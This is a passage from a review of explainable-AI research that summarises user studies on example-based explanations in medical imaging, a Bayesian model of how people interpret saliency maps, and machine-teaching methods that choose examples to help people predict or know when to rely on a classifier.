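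In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Each participant assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked without a model in the first stage, saw a model's estimate in the second, and saw the estimate and an explanation in the third. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed the parts of training images that the model identified as similar.

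Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanations, though this second drop was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better on average by adopting its estimates. Every participant went through the stages in the same order, so practice could also account for part of the improvement.

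Results varied widely around the average. Between the second and third stages, six participants improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who these participants would be. The explanations slightly raised participants' confidence but did not significantly affect their trust in the model or their reliance on it.

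Several participants could not see the resemblance that the explanations relied on. One did not understand why the model compared the image with fetuses of completely different ages, and another complained that the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the image. Sonographers normally estimate fetal age from measurements such as head circumference, and Nicolson and colleagues suggest that explanations based on visual similarity may not match this way of thinking.

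The model chose its comparisons by its own measure of similarity, but an example can teach a person only if that person notices what it has in common with the case. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) checked whether a radiologist saw the same similarities as a related model that classifies masses. The radiologist compared 30 highlighted image areas with the prototypes the model had matched to them and judged 20 of the pairs to be clinically similar. This result is preliminary because it comes from one radiologist, but it suggests that a model and a clinician can disagree quite often about what looks alike. The learner in the pneumothorax study could have had the same problem if participants had not been able to see the pixel probabilities.

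### Similar images with the same diagnosis

A much larger experiment avoided the fixed order by assigning people to different explanations at random. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images with and without AI, which was right on ten and wrong on two. One group saw similar images that shared the AI's diagnosis. The other groups saw a heat map, an explanation written by a language model, or only the AI's diagnosis and confidence.

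The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people's answers without AI.

| Shown with the diagnosis | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text from a language model | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with showing only the diagnosis and confidence, adding similar images raised accuracy by 2.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 2.4 points when the AI was wrong. The images seem to have made people follow the AI a little more, which raised overall accuracy only because the AI was usually right. The confidence intervals for these two groups overlap widely, so the difference may be due to chance. Barigye's smaller randomized study, *Developing an explainable artificial intelligence tool for training novices*, found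 no significant difference in accuracy among 219 novices who classified skin images after seeing either prototypes, examples, saliency maps, text from ChatGPT or no explanation.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, in which they had to name the skin disease themselves. Without AI, the physicians' first answer was correct in 11.5 percent of cases, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. According to Zewe's MIT account of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, they did best when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, with no explanation. The study's lead author suggests in that account that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, whereas other people use the explanation to form an opinion. The trainee radiologists' certification decisions fit this description of clinicians well.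 The learner model in the trainees' study has no diagnosis of its own and gets all its information about the case from AlbuNet, so it is closer to the non-clinicians.

Results for explanations of all kinds are similarly mixed. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

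### Examples for and against a diagnosis

Ud Din and colleagues are more optimistic about explanations based on examples, which eleven of the studies in their review used. They consider these results the most consistently positive for any type of explanation. Their strongest evidence, though, is an experiment by Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in which 118 people without medical expertise saw either saliency maps or altered images that would have changed the AI's diagnosis. The altered images did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the experiment cannot show that they help clinicians. Across the review, the median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rate about 60 percent of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

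The reviewed studies that tested examples with clinicians are small. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) showed similar cases to 16 clinicians, whose accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) showed six clinicians prototypes and scores for clinical attributes. These explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in the model's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

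In a third study, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave ten clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Compared with a single prediction, this improved accuracy and made the clinicians' trust better match the AI's reliability. Xu and colleagues' similar images, by contrast, all supported the AI's answer, so they didn't help people notice when it was wrong.

The teaching sets in the pneumothorax study resemble the two-sided approach because they gave participants reasons both to believe and to doubt the AI. Each set contained X-rays with both diagnoses, including two that the AI got wrong. This balance came from how Folke and colleagues restricted the pool of sets, not from the learner model, which treats the AI's mistakes like any other examples. A fair test of that approach would compare such sets with examples that only support the AI's diagnosis, and would leave out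 the map.

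## A model of how people read saliency maps

The studies of photographs and X-rays built all their learner models from the classifiers that people had to predict. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto built one from theories about people instead. They assume that people compare a saliency map with the maps they would have drawn to justify each possible label, and lean toward the label whose map matches best. The model's predictions for 89 photographs had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. Most of that agreement probably comes from one of the model's inputs, the answers other people gave without seeing a map.

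### A prior and a comparison

The model applies Bayes' rule to a person's beliefs about the AI. For a photograph x, a saliency map e and a label c, the person's belief that the AI chose c is

P(c|e, x) = p(e|c, x) P(c|x) / Σ p(e|c′, x) P(c′|x),

where the sum covers both labels on offer.

The prior, P(c|x), is the person's belief before seeing the map. Yang, Folke and Shafto measured it by showing the photographs without maps to a separate group and taking the share of people who predicted each label, so the prior includes belief projection. The study with 631 participants instead treated both labels as equally likely.

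The likelihood, p(e|c, x), is how probable it is that the person would have given this map as the reason for label c:

p(e|c, x) = λ e^(−λ(1 − s)).

Here s is the similarity between the AI's map and the map people draw for that label. It runs from 0 to 1, so 1 − s is the dissimilarity. The number λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike, and it is the only number the researchers fitted to people's answers.

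The exponential curve comes from a law of generalization that the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987. Someone who gets sick from one mushroom will also avoid others that look like it. According to Shepard's law, this tendency falls roughly exponentially as things seem more different, so each equal increase in dissimilarity reduces it by about the same proportion. If λ is 4, for example, every further 0.1 of dissimilarity cuts the likelihood by about a third. Yang, Folke and Shafto treat a person's own explanation like the first mushroom and the AI's map like the next one.

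To measure similarity, they compare the two maps pixel by pixel:

s = Σ eᵢdᵢ / (√Σ eᵢ² × √Σ dᵢ²),

where eᵢ is the value of the AI's map at pixel i and dᵢ is the value of people's average drawing there. The result is 1 if both maps highlight the same pixels in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no highlighted pixels in common.

### The quill and the toaster

In one trial, the AI labelled a photograph "quill", while people who saw no map leaned toward "toaster". Suppose they gave "quill" a probability of 0.3 and "toaster" 0.7. Suppose also that the photograph has four parts of equal size, and that the AI's map has a value of 1 on the part where people would mark a quill, 0.375 where they would mark a toaster, 0.65 on a patch of background and 0 on the rest. The square root of the sum of the squared values is 1.25. If each drawing covers only its own part, the map's similarity is 1/1.25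 = 0.8 to the quill drawing and 0.375/1.25 = 0.3 to the toaster drawing.

With an illustrative λ of 4, the likelihoods are 4e^(−0.8), or 1.80, for "quill" and 4e^(−2.8), or 0.24, for "toaster". The belief in "quill" is then

(0.3 × 1.80) / (0.3 × 1.80 + 0.7 × 0.24) ≈ 0.76.

The map has turned a minority guess into a fairly confident and correct prediction.

Written as log-odds, the same calculation is a simple sum:

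log-odds of "quill" after the map = log-odds before + λ(s for "quill" − s for "toaster").

Only the difference between the two similarities matters. A map that resembles both drawings equally leaves the belief at 0.3, whether both similarities are 0.9 or 0.1. Both might be high if the labels were two breeds of terrier, because people would mark the same dog for either label. Both would be low if the map highlighted something irrelevant, such as a corner of the sky. A person might take such a map as a sign that the AI had made a mistake, but the model cannot represent that reaction.

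### The experiment

The model's prior came from the 41 people who predicted ResNet-50's labels without saliency maps, and the model was tested on how well it predicted the answers of the 46 who saw maps. The maps were generated without the new model, using the random-mask procedure from the earlier studies.

Two other groups supplied the drawings. One group of 65 people outlined the object named by the true label. The other group, of 72 people, marked the regions they believed the robot had attended to when it found the object named by the alternative label. Yang, Folke and Shafto averaged the drawings for each photograph and label.

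The researchers tested 160 people in the first of these groups and excluded 95 because their drawings were too far from the consensus, taking this as a sign of inattention. They had preregistered a stricter limit but relaxed it because it would have excluded 82 percent. The results were almost the same under both limits. However, the model describes how an average person reads a map and leaves out real disagreement about which parts of a photograph matter.

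Maps raised fidelity from 33 to 47 percent on the AI's errors and lowered it from 86 to 83 percent on its correct answers. The model predicted 45 and 84 percent, although its inputs don't include whether the AI was right. The effect varied widely between maps, and 33 of the 89 lowered fidelity.

The researchers also compared the model with three reduced versions. They fitted λ to 88 photographs, predicted people's answers for the remaining one, and repeated this for every photograph. The table shows how much each reduced version's average squared error exceeded the full model's, with probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1.

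| Reduced model | What is different | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only | It ignores the map | 0.014 |
| Pixel differences | It adds up the absolute differences between the two maps | 0.005 |
| Symmetric curve | Its likelihood does not fall steadily with dissimilarity | 0.015 |

All three differences are statistically significant, but the version that used pixel differences still achieved almost two-thirds of the full model's improvement over the prior. Whether the model compares the maps therefore matters more than exactly how it measures their similarity.

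The last comparison is a weak test of Shepard's law. The symmetric curve gives similarities of 0.2 and 0.8 the same likelihood, so a close match can't count as better evidence than a poor one. At one setting the curve is flat, which makes this version identical to the prior alone, and the two have nearly the same errors. The result supports the idea that people count a closer match as stronger evidence, but other curves that fall steadily might fit as well as the exponential one.

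### How much the prior contributes

Yang, Folke and Shafto do not report how well the prior alone correlates with people's answers, but their other figures allow an estimate. Maps changed fidelity by 8 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points across photographs. The prior alone would therefore have a mean squared error of about 0.08² + 0.17² = 0.035, which leaves about 0.021 for the full model. These errors correspond to typical misses of about 19 points for the prior and 15 for the full model.

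Together with the average fidelity in each condition and the fit of the researchers' regression, these figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.8 between people's answers with and without maps. This isn't strictly comparable to the reported 0.86, which is a rank correlation rather than an ordinary one, but the prior clearly accounts for most of the model's agreement with people's answers. If nearly everyone expects the AI to classify an image as a barn before they see the map, most will still expect it afterwards, so a model given their initial expectations will predict their later answers.

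A more informative measure is how well the model predicts the change a map causes. By the estimates above, its squared error is about 40 percent lower than that of predicting no change, which is respectable for a model with one fitted parameter.

Some of this improvement might not depend on what the maps highlight, because maps in the earlier studies also seemed to make people more doubtful in general. If every map cut the odds of choosing the true label by 40 percent, whatever it showed, average fidelity would rise from 33 to 45 percent on errors and fall from 86 to 79 percent on correct answers. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that this rule alone would reduce the squared error by about 0.012, nearly as much as the full model does.

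The full model does better on the AI's correct answers, where it predicted 84 percent and people scored 83. This is some evidence that people respond to the content of a map, but none of the three reduced models included general doubt. The drawings may even have introduced some doubt into the full model. People can usually agree on where the real object is, but they may have to guess what the AI mistook for a quill. The average drawing for the wrong label would then be more spread out, and any diffuse map would resemble it.

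Other researchers have had similar ideas about comparison. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) describes reading a map as two steps, in which a person first finds the relevant features in the image and then judges how well the highlighted features align with them. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), people rated maps that marked words in a text, and they rated human-made maps above those from a standard algorithm only when the answer was correct. The paper suggests that people approve of a map when it marks the words they would have marked, and its authors admit they have judged maps this way themselves. These ratings measured how good people thought the maps were, though, and a person can like a map without being able to use it to predict what the AI will do.

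### Using the model to choose maps

Yang, Folke and Shafto used the model only to predict how people would respond to existing maps. A teacher model could also score many candidate maps for the same photograph by how strongly each would lead this learner to the AI's label.

If any map could be a candidate, the highest-scoring one would look as much as possible like people's drawing for the AI's label and as little as possible like their drawing for the other label. In the quill example, a copy of the quill drawing would have similarities of 1 and 0 and would raise the belief in "quill" from 30 to 96 percent. People would predict the label almost perfectly but learn nothing about why the AI chose it. A designer would therefore have to limit the candidates to maps that describe the AI accurately, for instance by choosing among the maps that several established methods produce for one photograph.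 Yang, Folke and Shafto also suggest using the model to pick out promising explanations before testing a new saliency method on people.

The need for drawings is another obstacle. Usable drawings for the 89 photographs came from 137 people, and each new photograph needs a drawing for every label being considered. The researchers note that the theory would be more practical if a computer could approximate these drawings. A trained network could also predict people's responses directly, but they object that this would use one black box to explain another. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a study in which this model chose the maps that people saw.

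### When saliency maps help people

Wider evidence suggests the right map would often matter less than the task. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Forty-seven of them compared giving people a map with giving them no explanation. Of these, 55 percent found a benefit, 30 percent found harm and 70 percent found no effect. The percentages overlap because many studies reported different results for different conditions.

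Müller found that saliency maps helped mainly when people had to predict or evaluate the AI, and mostly on the AI's errors. When people had to classify the images themselves with the AI's help, maps rarely improved their accuracy, and did so only when the AI was right. The finding about errors fits the results of Yang, Folke and Shafto but is not fully independent of them, because two of the four publications Müller cites most directly for it are their paper and the study of natural adversarial images by the same group.

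Maps also failed to help people understand why an AI confuses classes that look alike, such as two species of fox. The comparison model predicts this, because people would mark mostly the same parts of the animal for either species and the two similarities would cancel out. The model has more trouble explaining another result in the review, that maps did help people learn to predict how a classifier would label two very similar kinds of leaf. People who do not know the leaves have no clear idea of what to mark for each, so they must have learned from the training examples which highlighted features went with which label.

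Misleading saliency maps can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which a control group saw maps of whatever stood out visually in an image, computed without reference to the classifier. This group predicted the classifier's decisions less well than people who saw no maps. In the comparison model, too, a map can shift someone's belief even if the map has nothing to do with the AI.

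In Müller's reading of the findings, saliency maps show which parts of an image an AI uses but not what it detects there. The maps help when the location alone is enough to explain the AI's decision, as when a classifier relies on the background instead of the object. Detecting such biases is the use with the most consistent support in the review, although people did not always reject a biased AI or recognize which features it had used.

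Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, found a case where maps did not expose a bias. Forty people compared maps from pairs of face-recognition models, a fair one trained on balanced data and a biased one trained on biased data. When the biased model's training data showed dark-skinned faces only from the front, people favored the fair model in 52.8 percent of trials, close to chance. When the data showed light-skinned faces only from the front, they favored the biased model in 58.1 percent. Missing poses in the training data may not obviously change which parts of an image a network relies on, which would make this bias hard to spot on a map.

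Adding information about what the AI detects in the highlighted areas seems to help. In every study Müller reviewed that combined maps with such information, the combination did better than maps alone. It is less certain whether the maps contribute much. In a small comparison in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts were right 75 percent of the time with concept-based explanations alone and 81.7 percent with maps as well (p = 0.09).

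Explanations help people who make decisions with an AI's advice only slightly on average. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments with 7,706 participants that compared advice plus an explanation with advice alone. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, so the average person with an explanation did better than about 54 percent of people without one. The gain was 0.11 for explanations that score or highlight features, which include saliency maps. Across all types of explanation, the studies with the lowest risk of bias found a gain of 0.05, not statistically different from zero. Haag left out experiments in which people predicted the AI's output, so these results provide little evidence about fidelity.

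### Maps with a known error

All these studies leave open how accurate a map must be, because nobody knows exactly what a real network relied on. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by simulating the AI. They generated wavy curves and added a peak or a valley to each at a random place. The simulated AI labelled a curve "Class A" if the added feature was a peak and "Class B" if it was a valley. Other peaks and valleys of similar size made the added one hard to find without help.

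The 200 participants saw each curve with a highlighted region and predicted the AI's label. They practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the labels of 20 more without it. The highlighting covered exactly the right region for some participants, while for others it was shifted so that only part of it overlapped that region. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

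| Overlap with the right region | Average accuracy | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy dropped clearly between 85 and 70 percent overlap and hardly changed below that. The difference between 100 and 85 percent was inconclusive. Small improvements in a map's accuracy may therefore make no difference to people when the map is poor, and perhaps also when it is already good.

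Even among participants shown perfect highlighting, some stayed near chance while others predicted the AI very well, and Baer and colleagues could not determine why. Unlike people labelling photographs, these participants had no idea beforehand which part of a curve should matter. They had no map of their own to compare with the AI's, and could succeed only by working out a rule from the feedback. The comparison model does not describe this kind of learning. A learner model for such a task would have to represent which rules people consider and how they choose among them.

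## Learners who compare stored cases, prefer simple rules or differ in expertise

People who have to work out an AI's rule from practice, like the participants in the experiment with curves, might copy whatever worked in a similar earlier case or look for the simplest rule that fits everything they have seen. They may also start out knowing different things, so one set of examples may not suit everyone. Researchers have built teaching systems around each of these assumptions. People learned something from these systems, but the user studies give little direct evidence that real learners behave as the systems assume.

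### Remembering where an AI fails

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, taught people when to rely on an AI. A person can answer each question themselves or let the AI answer it. The target inference is which of the two is more likely to be right.

The learner in this system begins with a prior rule, such as using the AI whenever a question seems hard. Each teaching example then adds a lesson ("rely on the AI here" or "answer this yourself") and a region of similar cases in which the person will apply it. A new case z belongs to the region of example zᵢ if

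K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ,

where K measures how similar two cases are and γᵢ is a cut-off that the person sets for that example. If several regions contain the case, the person follows the lesson with the most weight, and more similar examples carry more weight. If no region contains it, the person falls back on the prior rule. Mozannar and colleagues base this model on evidence that people make complex decisions by recalling similar experiences.

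For example, suppose ten questions lie on a line from 1 to 10, with similar questions close together. The AI answers only questions 1 to 6 correctly, while a person working alone gets only 7 to 10 right and so makes six errors. Showing this person that the AI answers question 3 correctly removes all six errors if they then trust the AI on every question within a distance of 3. A more cautious person who trusts it only within a distance of 1 still gets questions 1, 5 and 6 wrong. A bolder person who trusts it within a distance of 5 also relies on it for questions 7 and 8, and gets those wrong.

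Question 6 is a poor example for this learner because it is at the limit of what the AI can do. If its region reached question 7, the learner would get bad advice, so the lesson covers only one question. But questions 6 and 7 would be enough for a learner who always follows the nearest example, however far away it is, like the learner who places a cut-off halfway between two examples.

### Choosing examples and their regions

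The selection algorithm starts with an empty teaching set. At each step, it tries every remaining case with every possible region and adds the combination that most reduces the simulated person's errors. A designer can require the lesson to be right for a certain share of the cases in its region. If that share is 100 percent, Mozannar and colleagues prove that

L(D) ≤ (1 − 1/e) L(D*) + (1/e) L(∅).

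Here L(D) is the loss, or total penalty for errors, after the chosen examples, L(D*) is the loss after the best possible set of the same size, and L(∅) is the loss under the prior rule alone. Since 1/e is about 0.37, the algorithm achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible improvement. If a person would make 100 errors without teaching and 40 after the best set, they would make at most about 62 after the chosen set.

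The proof works because adding a region in which the lesson is always right never does harm, and each added region covers less new ground the more regions are already there. For problems of this kind, taking the best next step each time is known to work well. The guarantee applies only to people who generalize exactly as far as the algorithm intends.

Mozannar and colleagues therefore tried to influence how far people generalize. After answering a teaching question, participants saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They then saw two more questions, one just inside the region and one just outside it, and a list of ten words typical of the region. Finally, they wrote the lesson in a sentence of their own.

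### Half of the participants found the pattern

The user study used questions about pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. The researchers removed a supporting sentence from each pair, which made some questions impossible to answer with certainty and gave people a reason to use the AI. They found only a few small regions of error in a real question-answering model, so they simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the rest.

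The study had 150 participants, 50 in each of three groups. The first group learned from nine examples that the algorithm had chosen. The second group also answered nine questions with feedback and wrote lessons, but a method based on LIME chose the examples, and participants saw highlighted words instead of a description of the region. This group then viewed nine more examples. The third group had no teaching.

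Everyone then answered 15 test questions, of which the AI got seven right. For each one, they could write their own answer or press a button to use the AI's. The two taught groups had to decide without seeing the AI's answer, while the untaught group could see it first. The table gives F1 scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

| | Examples from the algorithm | Examples from LIME | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
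|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Share left to the AI | 55% | 45% | 49% |

People gained about as much in overall score from the algorithm's examples as the untaught group gained from seeing the AI's answers. The researchers also read the lessons people had written, without knowing the writers' test scores. Of the 50 people taught with the algorithm's examples, 25 correctly described where the AI succeeded and failed, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group.

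Another 14 people in the algorithm's group wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about something else, such as the type of question. One wrote that the AI was good at "people" when the region was about a specific group, such as musicians. The bold learner in the example above made the same mistake, which the description of the region was supposed to prevent. The remaining 11 wrote lessons that the researchers could not understand.

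People with correct lessons scored 62.8 overall, 9 points more than the others in their group. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that correct lessons may predict better performance. But most of the difference came from questions people answered themselves, on which those with correct lessons scored 73.9 and the others 60.6. On questions they left to the AI, the scores were 53.4 and 50.0. The AI alone scored 46.7, about what people would have scored on these questions if they had chosen them at random. So even participants who could describe the AI's weaknesses were only slightly better than chance at deciding when to use it. They may have scored higher mainly because they read more carefully.

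Mozannar and colleagues also noticed that people often did not follow their own lessons, though they had a lot to gain by doing so. If people in the algorithm's group had used the AI on exactly the seven questions it got right and scored 67.6 on the other eight, their overall score would have been about 83.

### When the algorithm knows less about the person

Before the user study, Mozannar and colleagues used simulated people to test what happens if the learner model is wrong. The simulated people were more accurate than the AI but relied on it too much. The researchers compared the simulated people's accuracy after 30 teaching examples with the accuracy they would have had by always making the better choice. The last column of the table gives the share of the teaching benefit that remained under each condition.

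| What the algorithm did not know | Points below the best possible accuracy | Benefit that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 6.4 | 100% |
| The person's prior rule | 6.9 | 95% |
| How far the person would generalize | 9.7 | 68% |
| Which questions the person gets right | 13.5 | 31% |
| All of the above | 15.1 | 15% |
| No teaching | 16.7 | 0% |

These are averages over ten simulations that varied a good deal, so only the large differences mean much. Knowing people's prior beliefs about the AI hardly mattered, perhaps because 30 examples cover enough cases to replace most of those beliefs. Knowing people's own abilities mattered much more, because teaching someone to ignore the AI on chemistry harms them if they are even worse at chemistry than the AI. But the algorithm's estimate of the probability that a person would make an error on a given topic could be off by up to 0.25 without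 any noticeable loss.

In the user study, the algorithm had no information about participants' prior rules or abilities. This probably did less harm than the simulations suggest, because an AI that is always right or always wrong on a topic makes the correct lesson obvious whatever the person's ability. The study therefore did not test whether a more detailed model of the person would have helped. Most real AI systems are right on some questions about a topic and wrong on others, so the person's ability would matter more.

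### Learners who forget

Participants in the user study could look at their written lessons during the test, so they didn't have to remember them. When people rely on memory, its limits can change which examples are best.

The earlier example of a classifier that labels objects by size, with a cut-off at 5.5, illustrates this. A learner who has seen one negative and one positive example judges a new object by recalling one of the two and copying its label. Each extra step in size between an example and the new object halves the odds that the learner recalls that example. After the pair (5, 6), an object of size 3 is two steps from the negative example and three from the positive one. The learner is therefore twice as likely to recall the negative example, which gives the correct label with a probability of 2/3. After the pair (3, 8), the distances are 0 and 5, and the probability rises to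 32/33.

| Pair shown | Accuracy if the learner always compares both examples | Accuracy if the learner recalls only one |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 6) | 100% | 67% |
| (3, 8) | 100% | 89% |
| (1, 10) | 100% | 90% |

The pair (5, 6) was the best for the learner who eliminates impossible cut-offs, and (1, 10) was useless. The order is reversed for the forgetful learner, because when the two examples are close together, this learner is almost as likely to recall the wrong one as the right one, whatever the size of the new object.

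The experiment by Patil and colleagues supports this idea, because people learned best from examples that a computer had chosen for a learner with limited memory. The computer put less emphasis on ambiguous items near the boundary between the categories (5 and 6 in the example).

Patil and colleagues also propose using such results to find out which learner model describes people best, since the better model should produce the better teaching sets. This test is useful, but several learner models can produce similar sets. For example, people who have perfect memories but cannot reliably tell a 5 from a 6 would also benefit from examples that are further apart.

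### Preferring the simplest rule

People who see a few examples may also look for a rule that explains them, and they usually try simple rules first. The University of Bergen's *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI* project, a collaboration with researchers in Valencia and two companies, focuses on examples that people find simple. A 2022 master's thesis of the same name from the project introduced the basic task. A neural network learns to answer yes or no depending on which letters appear in an image, and a person has to work out the network's rule from a few images.

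The learner in this task adopts the simplest logical rule that fits the examples. The teacher balances the complexity of the examples, such as how many letters they contain, against the fidelity the learner will reach. In other methods, a designer often has to choose between a simple explanation and an accurate one. Here the person infers the rule that serves as the explanation, so the designer controls only how much the person has to look at.

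Suppose that the network outputs "yes" if an image contains exactly one of the letters A and B, and that images with only A, only B, both or neither are equally common. The learner prefers rules that use as few letters as possible.

| Images shown | Letters to look at | Simplest rule that fits | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank (no) | 0 | Always no | 50% |
| Blank (no), A (yes), B (yes) | 2 | A or B | 75% |
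| Blank (no), A (yes), B (yes), AB (no) | 4 | A or B, but not both | 100% |

The last image is worth showing if 25 more points of fidelity justify two more letters. They clearly do for a simple network, but with a complicated rule, the last few points of fidelity could require a great many images.

The project's letters can also vary in size and angle, which don't affect the network's answer. Suppose the letter is large in the images with a single letter, and both letters are small in the image with two. "Yes if there is a large letter" then fits all four images and is simpler than the correct rule. If the letters are large in half of the images with one letter and in half of those with both, someone who adopts this rule will have a fidelity of only about 63 percent. Telling people that size doesn't matter would prevent this mistake. Showing all the letters at the same size would also prevent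 it, but the designer would first have to realize that people might consider size.

In 2023, the project's researchers studied this problem in several experiments, varying whether participants knew which features were relevant. Participants identified the network's rule more successfully from examples chosen by the trade-off than from random ones. This supports the method, but chosen examples can beat random ones even if people don't reason as the learner model assumes. For example, any reasonable selection method would avoid showing the same combination of letters twice, while random selection might repeat it.

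An experiment with 295 people also supports the emphasis on simplicity. Ham and colleagues found that learners worked out hidden bead patterns better when their teachers had made simpler necklaces. But the researchers' comparison with human teachers suggested that people also interpret examples using expectations that a measure of simplicity doesn't include.

People may not see reliance on irrelevant features as a problem even when an explanation shows it. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) simulated an AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger, and explained its judgments with other images that the AI supposedly treated as similar. Participants rated the AI more highly when these images matched the original in relevant ways, such as the person's distance from the tracks. They generally did not mind if the backgrounds also matched, and sometimes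 preferred it. A matching background could mean that the AI was using the scenery, but people may simply have seen a closer match as a better one. If so, a learner model that assumes people will infer reliance on the background would be wrong.

### From letters to curves

People can easily name and count letters. The Bergen project's more recent work deals with time series, such as heart recordings, where people may not know which part of a curve to look at. An earlier tool from this research let people explore a classifier freely, but non-experts could not make use of that freedom.

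Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification*, tried to simplify the examples by replacing each curve with a few straight lines. They measured *complexity* as the share of the original points that remain. For example, reducing a curve of 24 points to four straight lines keeps five points, so its complexity is 5/24, or about 0.21. They measured *loyalty* as how often the classifier gives simplified curves the same labels as the originals.

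They compared four simplification methods on 28 datasets and concluded that simplified curves were much better than the originals for explaining classifiers, especially when the curves had repeating patterns or were fairly predictable. However, neither measure depends on what a person concludes from the curve. For example, a classifier might give a simplified heartbeat the same label as the original because of a slight slope that nobody would notice.

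Words can direct people's attention more precisely. In *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations*, Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues (2026) chose three typical curves for each label a classifier assigns. They had a language model write short rules describing how the groups differed, with phrases such as "sharp drop" or "slow recovery". Twenty people, mostly graduate students in computer science, each learned about one classifier from the curves alone and about another from the curves and rules. They then predicted the classifier's labels for ten new curves.

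| | Curves only | Curves and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, both tasks | 78.4% | 86.1% |
| Fidelity, easier task | 79.8% | 93.0% |
| Fidelity, harder task (heart recordings) | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Confidence on the harder task, from 1 to 5 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

On the easier task, the rules identified the part of the curve that mattered, and fidelity rose by 13 points. On the heart recordings, fidelity rose by only 2 points, but people became far more confident. Martí-Pérez and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous where decisions have serious consequences. A phrase like "slow recovery" is easy to remember but doesn't specify how slow the recovery must be.

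The study was small. It used the rules that had worked best in an earlier test with a language model as the learner, so ordinary rules might do worse. A standard clustering method chose the typical curves without a model of the person, so it is unclear whether better-chosen curves would have made the rules less necessary.

Participants with more experience reading time-series plots tended to have higher fidelity (a correlation of 0.51), while general knowledge of machine learning made almost no difference. The sample had only 20 people, so the true correlation could be quite different, but the result suggests that a useful learner model might need to include what a particular person already knows.

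### Fitting the learner to one person

In *I-CEE* (Image Classification Explanations tailored to User Expertise), Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023) criticize Bayesian teaching for treating all users the same. Their system, which has the same name, tries to find out what each person knows and chooses examples accordingly.

I-CEE first analyzes the target model to find *concepts*, which are patterns in its internal features that together account for its labels. A concept might correspond to a color or the shape of a beak. The person then labels some images, and I-CEE fits an expertise score between 0 and 1 for each concept, so that a copy of the network with its concepts weighted by these scores gives the same labels as the person. A score of 1 means the person uses the concept as the network does, and 0 means the person ignores it.

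One simulation by Rong and colleagues used four classes: red cylinders, orange cylinders, red cubes and orange cubes. Someone who uses only color has high scores for the color concepts and low scores for the shape concepts, and can't tell a red cylinder from a red cube. This person needs examples that draw attention to shape, while someone who uses only shape needs examples that draw attention to color.

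The learner can differ from the network only in how much weight it gives to the network's own concepts, so it can't represent a birdwatcher who recognizes a species by something the network never uses. This limitation is more serious when the network relies on strange features, because people will then use few of the same features.

### Examples that correct a confident mistake

I-CEE chooses examples by a different principle from Bayesian teaching. Psychologists have found that people correct a mistake more readily if they were confident about it, which they call the hypercorrection effect. I-CEE tries to find images that produce this effect by giving each training image the score

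g(y|x) − g(y|x, e),

where g(y|x) is the simulated person's belief in the network's label y after seeing the whole image x, and g(y|x, e) is that belief when a saliency map e hides the parts the network did not use. If the belief is 0.6 for the whole image and 0.2 for the highlighted part, the score is 0.4. A high score means that the person would reach the network's label by looking at something else. Showing the image with its map and label can then teach the person what the network looks at.

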